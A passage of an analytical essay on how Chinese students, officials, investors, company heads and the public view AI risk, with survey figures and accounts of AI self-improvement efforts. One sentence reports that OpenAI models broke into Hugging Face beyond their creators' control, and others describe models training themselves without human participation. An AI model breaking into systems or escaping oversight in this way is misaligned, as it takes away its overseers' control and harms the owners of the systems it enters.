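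Others supported Lao Mein's point about money. Lao Mein said that the founder of the only Chinese group doing technical safety research was paying for everything himself. Someone from the group replied that its work, which used mathematical logic, was going slowly for lack of funding. A year later, Fu Jie told Sixth Tone much the same about his own research. The number of papers on the safety of advanced AI has grown since, so Lao Mein's estimates are probably out of date, but the complaint about careers is easy to believe. A young researcher who fears AI but can't make a living from safety work will look to outsiders much like one who isn't worried.

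### Surveillance and hidden power

Students and official commentators differ most clearly about surveillance. Official commentators discuss privacy, but they usually blame criminals, companies or foreigners for the risks. Chen Yixin's list of risks, for example, omits cameras run by his own government. Corvino and Li note that China has been expanding surveillance systems in major cities, often with facial recognition, and that there is little data on how citizens see the trade-off between safety and liberty.

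The students' answer doesn't settle that question. Corvino and Li's option was "surveillance or loss of privacy", with no mention of who was watching. A student who chose it might have been thinking of the police, a university or a shopping app, and this vagueness made it safer to choose. Still, a nervous student could have chosen misinformation, which the authorities complain about constantly. Surveillance came first even though students had given their WeChat IDs, which suggests that the worry is real and that many felt able to express it in this form.

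Some young scholars have discussed hidden power in more detail. In October 2025, the China Academy of Art's Institute of Network Society held a conference in Shanghai at which 24 groups of young scholars presented their work. Cowhig's translation *Young PRC Scholars Discuss AI and Society* (2026) lists topics such as:

- the Chinese gay dating app Blued, which shapes who becomes visible to whom and how users judge possible partners
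- AI platforms that silently edit what people write or read to push an agenda
- political pressure on AI models to conform, including but not only China's DeepSeek
- highly paid AI work in eastern China and poorly paid data labelling in the west
- American technology businesspeople who use AI to promote right-wing politics

Liu Yisi, a researcher at the institute, opened the young scholars' forum. According to the institute's Chinese report, he warned that technology companies were breaking people's most intimate emotions down into data, building models from them and selling them back as products. A doctoral student, Zhu Yun, then introduced a panel on AI as an "emotional prompter", which feeds people their feelings as a teleprompter feeds them lines.

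None of the topics Cowhig lists is about machines escaping human control. For these scholars, AI is dangerous because of the people and companies who already control it. An art academy naturally attracts such work, and computer scientists of the same age would probably have chosen other subjects. But fear of censorship doesn't explain why loss of control is missing. Extinction would have been a safer topic than political pressure on DeepSeek, since the state-run *Global Times* published a report, which Cowhig also translated, that AI could destroy humanity.

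The scholars also discussed the pressure to make models politically acceptable. Official commentators have no reason to call this a risk, because the national chatbot standard treats it as a legal duty. The scholars discussed the biases of American models too, but a conference summary can't show whether they thought both countries had the problem or found it easier to mention China alongside the United States.

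Students' behaviour fits Liu's warning better than their own fear of surveillance. *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, surveyed 1,078 young people, mostly students, about AI and friendship. Its report, *AI进入大学生社交圈* (2026) ("AI enters students' social circles"), found that 43 percent told a chatbot all or most of their private troubles. Asked why, 45.61 percent said there were things they were too embarrassed to tell friends, and 40.14 percent said AI didn't judge them and felt safer. One student in Xi'an told it about her poor grades and her quarrels with her parents almost every day. The survey covered a different group from the students who had put surveillance first two years earlier, but it shows how willingly young people will give a company information they might not want anyone to collect.

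### Jobs and dependence

Corvino and Li's list of the AI risks that students ranked does not include unemployment. The closest option, "wealth inequality", ranked low. Other evidence suggests that young people are more concerned about work than that result implies. Unemployment was one of the main fears in Zeng and Sun's survey, and Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, expected AI to match his own work within a year.

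In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the two countries' economic outlooks and job prospects. An article on the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, *怕被取代 vs. 怕學不會，解析美中新世代看待 AI 的「安全感落差」* (2026), sums up the contrast as fear of being replaced versus fear of failing to learn.

Good prospects can't be the whole explanation, because many young Chinese don't have them. In May 2026 a reporter visited ten professionals in their twenties who had gathered in a living room on the edge of Hangzhou. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a *New York Magazine* report, describes them as part of a generation facing 18.9 percent unemployment and very expensive housing. Their host, barely past 20, first had to show them how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China, then taught them to build websites and apps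 with OpenAI's Codex. They had come to learn AI, not to discuss whether it was safe, and they saw it as a way to work for themselves outside the big technology companies.

Older people apparently feel the same pressure. In August 2026 Tencent and researchers at Fudan University reported that 62.0 percent of respondents to their survey feared losing out to someone who understood AI better, according to China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作？* (2026) ("Will AI take our jobs?"). Fewer feared being replaced by AI itself.

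This attitude suits the authorities well. If the danger is a better-trained colleague, the remedy is to study harder, and nobody has to slow the adoption of AI. But young people may hold this attitude without having been persuaded by official reassurance such as Yang Jianlei's. With youth unemployment at 18.9 percent, job seekers have a good reason to learn AI regardless of what they read in the newspapers.

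In 2026, students and official commentators agreed most closely about mental dependence on AI. In July, *China Youth Daily* published another survey, of 1,032 students, in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* (2026) ("Over nine in ten students surveyed use AI as an 'all-round study companion'"). It found that 98.55 percent used AI for their studies and 47.09 percent did so almost every day. When asked about problems, 57.07 percent mentioned wrong or outdated answers, and 48.06 percent said they relied on AI so much that their ability to think, solve problems and write was declining.

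Two months later, a commentator gave students the same warning in the *People's Daily* article *别被“遇事不决问AI”困住* (2026) ("Don't get trapped by 'when in doubt, ask AI'"). The commentator cited a Fudan survey in which nearly 80 percent of new students already used AI habitually. Narrow instructions, the commentator said, bring answers that match what a student already believes, until the student mistakes this comfortable view for the whole world. The commentator advised students to read more books, meet different people and listen to a range of opinions.

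The percentages are weak evidence that students chose this concern for themselves, because *People's Daily* asked them about studying and supplied the answers. The students' stories are more convincing because they describe problems they noticed themselves. Song Haoyun, who studies English in Shandong, practised conversation only with AI and then struggled to form basic sentences when he talked to real people. He also lost many marks in a translation test. Liu Jiahao, who studies aircraft manufacturing, handed in code from a chatbot whose results didn't match his measurements at all.

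Official editors can print such stories freely because the stories blame nobody in power, and local newspapers carry them too. Huashang Daily's *AI“伴读”下的大学生* (2026) ("University students with AI as a study companion"), from Xi'an, warned of "cognitive outsourcing", in which students let AI do their thinking. In the newspaper's survey, more than half of respondents said AI had a positive effect. Comparing this with the 80 percent in 2024 doesn't show that students have become less hopeful, because Corvino and Li asked a different question, whether AI would do more good than harm for society.

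### Extinction

Qing Yuan's essay of November 2026 expressed more alarm about extinction than most of the students had in 2024, when 63.71 percent weren't worried about a threat to humanity. The difference may come from the two-year gap rather than from a divide between students and officials. The two *China Youth Daily* surveys were about studying and friendship, so they don't show whether students have become more worried too.

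Official writers also disagree among themselves. In a 2026 journal article, translated by Cowhig, the senior Marxist philosopher Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says that AI can greatly surpass human thought and will replace more and more of it, but can hardly replace it completely. He argues that human thinking comes from social life, practice and history, which AI lacks. He also reasons that because humanity was able to create AI, it "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

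That conclusion doesn't follow, because OpenAI created the models that broke into Hugging Face and didn't control them when they did it. A system can also be dangerous without completely replacing human thought. Wang's confidence and Qing Yuan's alarm both appeared in party-approved journals in the same year, so a student could have taken either view without contradicting an official position.

A pause is a more sensitive subject. In the 2024 survey, 35.16 percent of students wanted to halt large-scale AI development for at least six months. That was a minority, but a large one for an opinion that official outlets hardly ever print. Even Zeng Yi, whom they did print, only wanted to slow down on the way to superintelligence. The survey question specified a "worldwide" halt, so supporting it didn't mean asking China to fall behind. This is the clearest case of a difference between the students'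 opinions and official commentary, and it is hard to explain as an attempt to please the authorities.

### Rules and cooperation

Corvino and Li had the least trust in the two survey answers that agreed most closely with government policy. They considered most of their questions apolitical, but not those on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. A student who feared the consequences of disagreeing with the government could easily guess which answers it would favor. Responses were anonymous, but each student had supplied a WeChat ID, and Chinese users register their accounts with a phone number.

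Still, the demand for regulation is probably sincere. In the *China Youth Daily* survey on studying, 83.24 percent wanted their universities to set rules for AI tools, even though they would have risked little by saying no. Support for regulating AI is also common in the United States, where polls that Corvino and Li cite found between 55 and 82 percent in favour, depending on the question.

Corvino and Li were more surprised that the students were also so optimistic, since in other countries people who are hopeful about AI tend to want less regulation. Official commentators see no conflict between optimism and support for regulation. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that stronger legal safeguards may be one reason for Chinese optimism. On this view, people trust AI because they expect the state to regulate it.

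But students and officials may want the state to regulate different things. The government's binding rules focus most on political content, while students worry most about surveillance and loss of privacy. Some of the 85.3 percent may have wanted protection from the government's own surveillance, but the question was too general to reveal such a disagreement.

Students and officials again seem to agree on cooperation. Xinhua told foreign audiences in *#AmazingChina* (2026) that the risks of AI cross borders and "no country can tackle them on its own". In the survey, 60.7 percent of students rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li take this as support for cooperation, and most of these students probably did mean it that way. But a student who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also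 have rejected the statement.

Students and official commentators are overlapping groups. In April 2025, more than 20 experts and young scholars met at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to discuss AI and research on socialism, and the party secretary of its Academy of Marxism gave an address, according to Marxism Research Network's *The First 2025 Young Scholars Symposium of the Academy of Marxism*. The meeting was partly meant to train young theorists. Some of them may soon write official commentary, which gives them a good reason to learn its style now.

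Lao Mein, who wrote under a pseudonym on a foreign website, said China didn't want parity with the United States: "We want AI hegemony." Stopping the race while behind, Lao Mein argued, would be the same as losing it. Neither Xinhua nor the students said this about cooperation. In the follow-up post, Lao Mein thought China would accept a treaty only if it guaranteed Chinese superiority, and that Washington might also have to make a major concession, such as pressing Taiwan to accept reunification.

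One commenter asked why a good argument couldn't persuade Chinese leaders if, as Lao Mein had also written, they think like engineers and take ideas seriously. The commenter thought American restrictions on Chinese technology explained Beijing's suspicion better than old humiliations by foreign powers did, and that China might agree to a slowdown if the United States visibly stopped too. Lao Mein replied that no sane politician would trust foreign arguments over the country's own experts, most of whom did not yet take the danger seriously.

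Lao Mein is one person, and nobody knows how many young Chinese researchers would say the same anonymously. Official writers could hardly admit to wanting to win, even if they did, because they accuse the United States of seeking hegemony in AI and present China as the country that wants to share the technology.

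## What did investors and company heads make of the warnings?

Investors and heads of AI companies influence the pace of Chinese AI more directly than any student or professor. They talk about AI constantly, but mostly about products, markets and valuations. Someone who doubts those valuations may or may not think AI is dangerous, as was true of the professors who doubted its usefulness.

### Three investors

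Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and the AI company 01.AI. In October 2025 he told the Digital Bridge conference in Kazakhstan that the world's largest technology companies were neglecting safety to get ahead of one another. "They are moving too fast, without proper testing of the systems," he said, according to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). He thought this could cause a crisis large enough to make the whole industry more cautious.

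Lee proposed making companies pay for the damage they do. He gave the example of credit card companies, which start preventing fraud on their own when they lose money to it. This works for frequent harms that a company can afford, but less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns and there may be nobody left to sue it.

Lee also described two bad futures: in one, criminals or other bad actors get hold of superintelligent models, and in the other, somebody uses AI to control society as in *1984*. In both, people misuse AI that still does what they want. Lee evidently takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but his account of the danger is closer to state security minister Chen Yixin's than to Hinton's.

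Official outlets in China have often featured Lee on other subjects. In February 2026 he was a guest on a Spring Festival programme from the state broadcaster's mobile service, where he discussed trends in AI and the skills young people need, according to the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026). In August he launched a book at Peking University. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reported his view that AI will have the advantage wherever data is involved, leaving people to rely on intuition, emotion and personal contact. Official outlets continued to feature him after he complained about untested systems, though he had made that complaint abroad and had not singled out Chinese companies.

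It is hard to say whether Lee has become more worried over time. The introduction to Project Syndicate's 2020 feature about him, *The Art of AI*, called many of AI's dangers "overhyped", but an editor may have written it, rather than Lee.

Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, known in English as Allen Zhu, is a well-known sceptic about AI investments, though not about the technology itself. His remarks below are about business rather than safety. He put no money into Chinese developers of large language models in the first year of the boom, preferring "applications and those that can commercialise immediately" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*). Shen reported in the same newspaper that Zhu's fund had also sold several investments in humanoid robots because he doubted that they had a market. In Huawei's *Small companies should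 embrace AI, says VC investor Allen Zhu*, he told start-ups to adopt ChatGPT immediately or go out of business.

A different Zhu Xiaohu, a researcher at the Center for Safe AGI, does worry about extinction. His profile on the Future of Life Institute's *Xiaohu Zhu* page describes existential safety as extremely important. Anyone searching for "Zhu Xiaohu" and "AI risk" could easily mistake the researcher's opinions for the investor's.

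Lu Qi, a former Microsoft and Baidu executive who now funds start-ups, gave widely read talks on large models in 2023, mainly about the opportunities they created for new companies. Lee is therefore the only one of the three with a developed public position on safety. He is one investor, and he also runs an AI company, so his views can't be taken to represent Chinese venture capital.

### From "keep innovating" to machines that train themselves

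Company heads have said more. Robin Li of Baidu, who had hosted Musk and Gates at Boao in 2015, told a forum in Beijing in May 2023 that the greatest threat to humanity was an end to innovation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. His best-known complaint about large models is commercial. The South China Morning Post reported that he thought China had too many of them and "too few AI-native applications".

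Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security software company 360, was more alarmed but reached much the same conclusion. In the spring of 2023 he predicted that a later generation of GPT models would become conscious, and said that self-improving models could pose unpredictable dangers. But he rejected the pause letter, saying that the greatest *insecurity* (不安全) would be to stop developing. His slogan relies on *anquan* meaning both "safety" and "security". It is a reasonable claim about national security, since a country without advanced AI may be at the mercy of one that has it. But it makes no sense as an answer to the danger of conscious machines, because building them faster would bring that danger closer.

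By 2026 the discussion had moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and could drive an intelligence explosion. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), had prepared the way for this discussion in September 2025, when he said that human-level general intelligence was a certainty and that "the ultimate goal is ASI", or artificial superintelligence (quoted in Johnson, 2025). The newsletter post *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* called Wu China's "first ASI evangelist".

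At the same conference a year later, Wu put numbers on his prediction, saying that machines now do less than 3 percent of all thinking but would eventually handle 99.9 percent of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). This matches his forecast of a thousandfold lead, since 1,000 parts out of 1,001 is 99.9 percent. To get there from 3 percent, machine thinking would have to grow more than 30,000-fold relative to human thinking.

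A reader of Hinton or Zeng Yi would want to know who is in charge once people do only a thousandth of the thinking. In Yicai Global's account, Wu's only answer is that "the more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become", and that people will have more time to appreciate the beauty of life. He also announced that Alibaba would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Alibaba plans to sell machine thinking by the unit, so it has a strong commercial interest in describing this future as pleasant.

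Alibaba also described a working example of self-improvement, reported by 李 (2026) in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ("For machine thinking 1,000 times that of humans, Alibaba plans three things"). The model Qwen3.8-Max found its own weaknesses, designed experiments, built training data and judged the results. It did this for more than a month with no human participation, completing 33 useful rounds. The new version's score on an independent index rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba's engineers also used other training techniques, so self-improvement doesn't account for the whole gain. Later models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, are meant to move "towards ASI".

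*Zhejiang Daily*, the party newspaper of Alibaba's home province, reported the self-training as good news and wrote that it opened up new possibilities in the search for superintelligence. Xinhua's Zhejiang website reposted the article on 23 September. Eight weeks later, in the party journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan cited the same kind of process, AI's "continuous self-evolution", as one reason to fear for human survival. The newspaper's enthusiasm probably reflects local pride in a Hangzhou company more than any view on risk.

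Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), has talked about both sides. In July 2026 he sent employees a letter about a two-year research plan called "Touch High", which TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) also reported. The plan has four priorities:

- tasks that take an AI system hours or weeks
- groups of AI agents that organise their own work
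- models that train themselves completely
- safety governance

字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move three mountains") explains that the first three are obstacles on the way to general intelligence. The fourth is there because AI will need limits once it passes human intelligence. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares, and it intends to spend the money by the end of 2027. The letter gives no definite figure for how much of that will go to safety.

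*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang, who heads a leading Chinese laboratory, called self-improvement a critical route to general intelligence and acknowledged that it would create new risks for human oversight. He is pursuing this method himself, and the danger he acknowledged also worries Western researchers. Tencent's chief AI scientist was less enthusiastic and called self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reported.

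Some people in the industry thought there was little to worry about yet. Qu Ao (瞿骜), a former member of ByteDance's AI research team, said in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) ("AI giants hit the brakes together, but real RSI is still far off") that recursive self-improvement was still a gimmick. AI agents could write code, run it, look at the results and try again, but in his view these were only partial loops. Alibaba announced its month of unattended training two days after his interview appeared. Qu could still call that a partial loop, since people had chosen the goal and built the model that did the work, but the part people do is shrinking quickly.

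### Do the companies act on it?

Nathan Labenz, host of the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, spent two weeks talking to Chinese researchers and company leaders in July 2026. According to the notes to the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, five of the ten Chinese companies considered publish safety evaluations. One large technology company runs an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and writes a report on it, so ignorance of the warnings can't explain why companies don't do more.

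Labenz also found that Chinese AI companies had not kept a promise they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies from several countries, including Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. He guesses that Chinese companies and the government both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. That fits the regulator's conduct in 2023, when it kept finished chatbots off the market for about six months while officials wrote the rules. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a framework, and the Chinese signatories had already agreed to publish theirs. Labenz quotes nobody by name, and Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though he criticizes Anthropic's own retreat from firm commitments.

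In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, gives a less flattering explanation. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, leaving the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and expecting to build on the results. Copying is cheaper than research, so this is sensible as long as the Americans solve those problems and publish the solutions before a Chinese laboratory catches up.

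### Human-level AI, but not superintelligence?

According to jacquesthibs, who offers this only as an impression, Chinese AI companies are starting to be "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that AI as capable as people is coming, but not AI far beyond people. If that is right, it would explain a lot about which risks they worry about. Someone who expects a very good digital employee will worry about faults and misuse, while someone who expects a far superior mind may worry about who would be in control.

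DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building general intelligence, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes. Moonshot, another leading laboratory, has stated the same goal. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn in the physical world, rather than from software that rapidly rewrites itself. Robots take time to build and test, so on that view there would be no sudden leap.

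Wu is an obvious counterexample, since he named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal a year before jacquesthibs wrote, and his engineers have planned models with it in mind. Chorzempa also thinks Chinese companies are more serious about self-improvement than most people believe, though he admits few colleagues agree. In August 2026, the Yicai column *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* told Chinese business readers that leading laboratories around the world were turning from human-level AI to superintelligence.

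Part of the disagreement is about what counts as belief. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who use the term AGI constantly without believing in it. An executive may likewise say "superintelligence" to impress investors. *Beijing Business Today* noted that Wu's message had changed from self-improving superintelligence in 2025 to intelligence as a mass-produced commodity in 2026, and commented that Alibaba had filled its shelves but still had no hit product.

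The claim is therefore wrong about Alibaba's stated goal, but it may be right about what many Chinese companies plan for. In his speeches, Wu expects superintelligence and doesn't appear to fear it. Amodei and Altman expect it too, but they talk about the danger when they discuss it. That is much rarer among Chinese company heads, of whom Tang comes closest.

### Are American warnings good for business?

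Many people in Chinese technology think American executives warn about AI because it is profitable. *Global Times* printed versions of this argument against Amodei, but the argument doesn't depend on any hostility to China. Suppose a government responds to the warnings by requiring safety tests that cost $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a tenth of a percent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $20 million would have to close, so the large company would be rid of future competitors. Rules against releasing model weights would help the large company even more, because they would remove products that customers can download for free.

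Zhipu has a direct stake in this because it gives away powerful models. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports Tang Jie's argument that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers. Fu Ying had made a similar case for open models. Tang was addressing Beijing as much as Washington, because Chinese officials were then considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. But once thousands of people have copied a model, the company that released it can't withdraw it as it could a chatbot. Labenz heard in China that the authorities there could suppress a dangerous open model by pressuring cloud providers, but this wouldn't protect other countries.

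Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejected the charge that such warnings are advertising. In posts quoted by AfroTech, he wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

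Coxon had just given up his job, and Hubinger was admitting that his employer can't yet control what it is trying to build, so it is hard to explain either warning as salesmanship. Investors didn't welcome the prospect of a slowdown either. According to 凤凰网, after Anthropic and OpenAI signalled that they might go slower, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 percent during trading and an index of chip companies fell by almost 6 percent. Chip companies and Anthropic have different investors, but AI companies depend on the same expectation of endless growth to raise money.

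Sincere researchers can still work for a company whose lobbyists want convenient rules. Anthropic may believe that AI is dangerous and also prefer remedies that hurt its competitors. Its proposed remedies therefore deserve suspicion, especially when they burden other companies. The same suspicion applies to Wu and Tang. Wu's company, Alibaba, sells computing power, Tang's company, Zhipu, depends on open models, and each man's view of safety suits his company.

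### Jack Ma's fall and return

Official outlets judge Chinese business figures as well as quote them, and their treatment of Jack Ma has varied the most. In November 2018 *People's Daily* named him among 100 people to be honoured for contributing to China's economic reforms, and revealed that he was a party member. In August 2019 he opened the Shanghai AI conference with Musk. But when he retired as Alibaba's chairman the next month, a *People's Daily* commentary said there was no Jack Ma era, only Jack Ma in the era.

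On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of holding back innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to list its shares in what would have been the largest offering in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. An antitrust investigation of Alibaba followed in December and ended with a fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months.

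On 2 February 2021 the *Shanghai Securities News*, a financial newspaper that belongs to Xinhua, carried a front-page commentary praising Chinese entrepreneurs. Its examples included Pony Ma of Tencent, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi and Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, but not Jack Ma. Bloomberg reported the omission as a snub. The commentary named only a handful of people and did not claim to be complete, so the omission alone would prove little. But it is very unlikely to have been an oversight, because Jack Ma was China's most famous entrepreneur and had given his speech three months earlier.

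Investors had learned to read official outlets closely for news of Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. In May 2022 the state broadcaster reported that the authorities in Hangzhou had taken action against a person surnamed Ma. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 9 percent before it became clear that the report was about someone else.

Ma returned just as publicly on 17 February 2025, when Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing. The state broadcaster showed Ma in the front row and shaking Xi's hand, though he was not among the six entrepreneurs who spoke. The economy was weak, the government wanted private companies to invest again, and Alibaba had become one of the country's main developers of AI.

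### Liang Wenfeng, and whether views on AI mattered

Liang Wenfeng was also there. He had been almost unknown outside the industry until 20 January 2025, when the evening news showed him speaking at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. His company, DeepSeek, released its R1 model the same day, and within a week the model had alarmed American investors. Official outlets then presented the company as proof that American chip controls had failed. Liang rarely speaks in public, so he gave them very little to quote. The goal he described to investors in 2026 became known only through a leak.

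Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, was more forthcoming. In November 2025 he told the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises, that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over most jobs within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should warn people, though DeepSeek remained in favour of the technology.

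Opinions about AI risk don't explain any of these changes in treatment. Ma told the Shanghai audience in 2019 that machines would never control people, and nothing suggests he had changed his mind when he fell from favour a year later for criticising regulators just before a very large share sale. He came back when the leadership needed private business. Liang became prominent because his company succeeded despite American restrictions. Zhou Hongyi remained a member of China's top political advisory body after predicting conscious machines, and Lee appeared on a holiday programme after complaining about untested systems.

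Usefulness and loyalty fit these cases better, though they are hard to separate, since a disloyal company head soon stops being useful. Lee said the industry was moving too fast, but he was talking about the world's largest companies. Official outlets have not yet had to decide how to treat the head of a leading Chinese laboratory who asks Chinese companies, including his own, to slow down.

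## How worried is the Chinese public, and is that the media's doing?

Polls regularly find the Chinese public among the most hopeful in the world about AI. The figures vary a good deal because pollsters ask about different things, and only one of the main surveys asked about AI escaping control. It is harder to tell why people are optimistic, since the same people have experienced favourable news, useful apps and decades of economic growth at the same time.

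### What the main polls asked

The most quoted figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Ipsos asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, uses the Ipsos results. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data, which may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports.

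The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. When asked, "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?", 69 percent of respondents in China said the benefits were greater, compared with 35 percent in the United States. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. It found that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

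*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the survey with a question about runaway AI, comes from Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. Its researchers collected 2,000 valid responses online in July and September 2025 and did not survey Americans.

| Survey | What respondents said | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85 | Under 45 |
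| University of Melbourne and KPMG | For me personally, benefits outweigh risks | 69 | 35 |
| Edelman | I trust AI | 87 | 32 |
| Edelman | I embrace the growing use of AI | 54 | 17 |
| Center for International Security and Strategy | Uncontrolled general or super AI is a high or very high threat to China | 30 | Not asked |

### Why the figures for optimism differ

The Ipsos and Melbourne questions are similar, but the Melbourne researchers let people say that benefits and risks were balanced. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Chinese results, reports that 10 percent thought the risks were greater, which leaves about 21 percent in the middle. If most of that middle group would agree with the Ipsos statement when made to choose, the 69 percent who thought the benefits were greater would rise to close to 85 percent.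 The two results may therefore describe much the same opinion.

Edelman's two figures come from the same respondents, and at least a third of them trusted AI without embracing its growing use. Only 10 percent of all respondents rejected that growth, so most of this group neither embraced nor rejected it. Trusting a technology is a belief about how well it works, whereas embracing its growth is closer to a feeling about how it will change the country. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into how they act.

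Measures of worry vary just as much. In the Melbourne survey, 43 percent of Chinese respondents felt at least moderately worried about AI, and 67 percent were concerned about its possible bad outcomes, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. A journalist could honestly report that 10, 43 or 67 percent of Chinese people were uneasy about AI, depending on the question.

Even the same company's figures for the same question can vary a lot. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put trust in AI at 72 percent in China, 15 points below the October poll, while the American figure was 32 percent both times. Edelman also reported that Chinese trust rose by 9 points between November 2023 and the October poll, which implies that it was 78 percent in November 2023. The October poll's margin of error was 3.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain swings of this size. Opinion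 may have changed, or the companies that supply respondents may have supplied different kinds of people.

Oddly, 85 percent of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI in the October poll also agreed that "generative AI is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 44 to 49 percent in the other four countries. Chinese users may like AI and still feel that they can't avoid it. Or many of them may tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, in which case the 87 percent who trust AI and the 85 percent who agreed with the Ipsos statement are both too high. The Melbourne question is less vulnerable to this habit because respondents were asked to choose between risks and benefits.

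A year after the survey in the AI Index, Ipsos (2026) found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI. But 79 percent said they did not always trust AI tools and used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared. That is hard to reconcile with the 87 percent trust figure unless people mean different things by "trust", since someone can trust AI as a technology and still check its answers.

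### Who is missing

All these surveys of China relied largely or wholly on people who answer online questionnaires. Stanford HAI warns that such samples can contain too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, a group in which the Melbourne study includes China. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for respondents' age and education, but no statistical control can recover the opinions of people who never join a panel, such as elderly farmers who rarely go online.

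Poorer people may well be more worried. Edelman asked whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI or gain real advantages from it. In China, 36 percent of the poorest quarter expected to be left behind, compared with 21 percent of the richest. A survey panel with too few poor respondents would therefore make the public look more optimistic than it is.

This problem is unlikely to explain the whole gap with the United States, though. If the Melbourne researchers could not reach a quarter of Chinese adults, and only 40 percent of that group thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the national figure would fall from 69 to about 62 percent, still far above the American 35.

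### The one question about uncontrolled AI

The Melbourne researchers asked about 13 possible harms, including hacking, misinformation, bias and environmental damage, but not extinction or loss of control. The closest was "system failure", which most people would probably understand as a crash. Edelman asked whether AI would help or worsen issues such as poverty, mental health and climate change. Ipsos asked whether AI products made people nervous, and those who said they did might have been worried about their jobs, their bank accounts or human extinction.

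The Tsinghua team gave respondents a list of 17 security challenges and asked how threatening each was to China. One was "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality". About 8 percent rated the threat very high and 21 percent relatively high. Another 31 percent rated it medium, 38 percent low or very low, and the rest were unsure.

| Threat to China | Average score out of 5 | High or very high (%) |
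|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60 |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 42 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34 |
| Climate change | 3.01 | 32 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 30 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25 |

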